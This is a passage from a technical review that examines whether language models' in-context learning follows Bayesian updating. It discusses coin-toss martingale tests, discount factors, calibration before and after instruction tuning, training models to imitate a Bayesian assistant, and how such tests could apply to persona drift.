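Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Their coin prompts stated that the tosses were independent and had the same unknown bias, then listed between 20 and 100 outcomes. Each model continued the list 200 times, and the researchers compared the drift in its continuations with the range expected by chance from a Bayesian reasoner.

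When the models added 25 tosses to a list of 50, most stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, violations became more frequent. Rare errors could explain part of the difference, since a model that errs on 1% of tosses has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore give more weight to short continuations, but they also found violations in short continuations on two other tasks, which used numbers from a bell curve and records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

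In the main bell-curve experiment, only GPT-3.5 passed the martingale test, but its predictions varied too little. The prompt gave the variance of the data as 1, so a Bayesian reasoner's predictions should have a variance of 1 plus some for uncertainty about the mean. GPT-3.5's predictions had a variance of 0.71, which can result from a sharpened output distribution but not from any prior over the mean.

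When predicting coin tosses, GPT-3.5 was too certain after seeing only a few, and its uncertainty then shrank too slowly as it saw more. A strong prior could explain the early certainty but not the slow learning afterwards. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. By contrast, *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) found that large enough transformers trained on known families of mathematical functions closely matched the Bayesian predictor, though they deviated from it on unfamiliar families.

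GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the martingale study, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have made them less Bayesian. Their closest comparison is between the larger GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but these are not a matched base model and assistant. GPT-4 also received the tosses in the user's turn of a chat. The models without instruction tuning violated the condition too, so post-training did not create the problem, though it may have worsened it.

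Later work has weakened the conclusion but not overturned it. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. In a detailed example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given to the ordinary question removed most of the drift.

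Some of that drift may come from the unusual request for a list of repeated answers. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it was asked normally but 50% when it was asked for such a list. Accuracy returned to 78% when the list began with five ordinary answers. The request evidently disturbed the model's answers, though its effect on the updating is unclear.

Kim and colleagues also note that a stable average is necessary for Bayesian updating but does not prove it. Another response, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), accepts that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction. It proposes replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how much this sensitivity reduces predictive accuracy, expressed as extra code length. If base models already fail the exact test, this measure could still show whether post-training makes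 the failure larger.

### Coin tosses before and after instruction tuning

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested several base and instruction-tuned models. Every model favoured heads before seeing any tosses. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, the number had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. As with personas, instruction tuning seems to help a model use a description.

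Actual tosses worked better than descriptions of the coin. Three tosses noticeably improved the predictions, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors and conclude that the updates themselves broadly follow Bayes' rule.

They then tested how quickly the models discounted earlier tosses, using a sequence of 100 tosses from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. They fitted a discount factor, γ, which multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence at each new toss. At γ = 1, earlier tosses keep their full weight. The forgetful rule in the earlier table has γ = 0.5. In a long sequence, the total weight of the tosses equals that of 1/(1−γ) new ones, and this number is the model's effective memory.

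| Model | γ, base | γ, instruction-tuned | Memory in tosses, base | Memory in tosses, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models as generally having much lower γ values, and suggest that these models may switch behaviour more readily when new evidence arrives. Llama and Gemma fit that description, but Mistral changed in the opposite direction, and three model pairs that disagree can't establish a general effect of post-training. A low γ also isn't necessarily a fault here, because the coin did change, and a Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also discount old tosses.

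The discount cannot carry over to personas unchanged. At γ = 0.47, six equally informative examples would have 99% of the effect of an unlimited number, so a model that had not adopted the persona by then would never do so. In the personality evaluations, however, the instruction-tuned Llama's answers kept moving towards the persona after the first few examples and eventually matched it nearly 100% of the time.

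### Predictions that overshoot

In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues gave seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and those of the larger models frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

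An evidence weight above 1 can't explain a lasting overshoot. If each toss counts K times, the prediction from a uniform prior is (K × heads + 1) / (K × tosses + 2). With 75 heads in 100 tosses, it approaches 75% as K grows but never passes it. Doubling the log-odds of the answer would cause an overshoot, turning 75% into 90%. The larger models may therefore have inferred the coin's bias well but given probabilities that were too extreme. Samanta and colleagues did not include base models, so the overshoot could come from instruction tuning, size or both.

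They also tested something closer to a persona. The models received 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced the film titles with anonymous labels so that the models couldn't rely on what they knew about the films. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but they did not reliably predict the rating better. In a medical task, they also became better at recognizing patients who exaggerated or played down their symptoms, but still tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes. As with the flight recommendations and the advice on Reddit posts, the models seem to infer more than they use in their answers.

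### Calibration

Consistency concerns how a model's predictions relate to one another. It differs from calibration, which compares predictions with outcomes. For example, the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated without learning anything from context. If half of all coins land heads 25% of the time and the other half 75%, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores every earlier toss.

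The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning.

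Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group's answer was right. In over 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, base models that answered directly, even very small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically by being overconfident.

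Their explanation is that pretraining tends to remove calibration errors because correcting them is an easy way to reduce the loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce its prediction loss. The model can make this correction only if it can anticipate its likely answer before it starts writing. SFT uses the same loss, so it should preserve calibration on text like its training data, but RLHF and DPO may not.

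A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B supports this. The base model and the SFT model were both better calibrated than the model trained with SFT and DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. In the Olmo 3 models, however, SFT removed much of the variety in the answers. Calibration and diversity may therefore decline at different stages of training, and neither is a good substitute for the other in studying how training changes personas.

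Base models were also miscalibrated in some settings. When they reasoned step by step on school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in too few of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can't adjust its confidence in an answer it has not yet worked out.

Sharpened output alone could explain overconfidence, but some changes after post-training look less uniform. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers in the chat version than in the base version. For a factual question, this is inconsistent, because a paraphrase is not evidence about the fact. For personas it might not be, since wording can be evidence about who is asking and what kind of reply they expect.

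### Training a model to update

Further training can also improve updating. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant in the flight task described earlier. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the traveller preferred. The ideal assistant's early guesses are reasonable but often wrong, and the model learns to make the same guesses. A second version learned from the traveller's actual choices instead.

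When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the Gemma versions again, the one trained on the ideal assistant's guesses agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. The version trained on the true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the starting model did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Training on the guesses also made the mistakes more Bayesian. When that version chose wrongly, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%. The version trained on the true choices gave them 48% and 26%.

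Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on the true answers cannot teach usable Bayesian beliefs in the same way. This seems too strong, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best possible prediction of the traveller's choice is the Bayesian one, so the training objective would lead the model to it. The ideal assistant's guesses probably work better as training data because they leave out the randomness in each traveller's choice, so the model can learn more from a limited dataset.

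Falck and colleagues had similar but less complete success when they fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on coin tosses and patient records. The model came closer to the martingale condition but still failed some of the checks. Kim and colleagues reduced drift by training a model to make its early predictions match its later ones, but this training did not always improve calibration. On one set of science questions, the fine-tuned model's calibration error was 0.19 when its list began with a single ordinary answer, compared with 0.13 for the original model asked normally.

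These results show that training after pretraining need not damage Bayesian updating. They are weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because the models tested were directly rewarded for good or consistent predictions on tasks like those in the tests. Training an assistant on helpful replies provides no comparable incentive to keep accurate probabilities for who wrote a text.

### From coins to personas

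Coin tosses are useful for testing these updates because researchers know exactly how much each toss should count as evidence. They have no agreed measure for a paragraph of text, where the order of the sentences often matters too. For example, an apology after an insult suggests a different person from an insult after an apology. A model that changes its answer when someone shuffles the sentences of a story may have understood the story, so a fair test of order needs separate examples that could have come in any sequence.

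In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model after each sentence of a story to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, among other emotions. The ratings followed smooth paths through a space with few dimensions, and linear probes could predict them from the model's activations. Adding a vector for an emotion to the activations moved the path in a predictable direction.

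This shows that researchers can track a changing judgement in free text, but a judgement can change smoothly without being consistent. A martingale test needs a forecast, such as how happy the ending will be, which should stay the same on average as the model writes the rest. A rating of the story so far is unsuitable because a happy opening can reasonably lead a reader to expect trouble. The study examines how judgements change through a story but does not establish how post-training affects them.

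The martingale condition does apply to a persona that stays fixed throughout a text. In the earlier worked example, the persona has a 5% prior, and the model should give the persona's usual answer with probability 42%. That answer raises the persona's probability to 9.5%, and the other answer lowers it to 1.7%. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average is still 5%. As the model continues its own writing, it may come to favour one writer or the other in an individual text, but the overall mix across texts should not move towards the assistant.

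*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies the same reasoning to simulated populations. If a model invents people one at a time and keeps the earlier ones in its context, later people can legitimately differ from earlier ones because the model is updating on what it has produced. But a systematic drift would mean that the hundredth person comes from a different population than the first, even though their order is arbitrary.

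A matched study could have a base model and its post-trained version continue the same plain-text openings many times, then compare the mix of writers near the beginning and end of the continuations. None of the experiments above does this. Gupta and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues compare related models, but on coins and factual questions, while Falck and colleagues compare GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are not closely matched. If only the post-trained model drifted towards the assistant, that would be evidence of a change that no fixed prior could explain, although researchers would still have to rule out sharpened output.

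It would help to compare each update with the model's own likelihoods, as suggested earlier for the nonsense questions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) defines a coefficient that does this, the correlation between the change in log-odds that the likelihoods predict and the change that actually occurs. But correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were all half the predicted size would still score 1. Fitting a line to the actual changes against the predicted ones would detect this error, because the slope would be 0.5 instead of 1.
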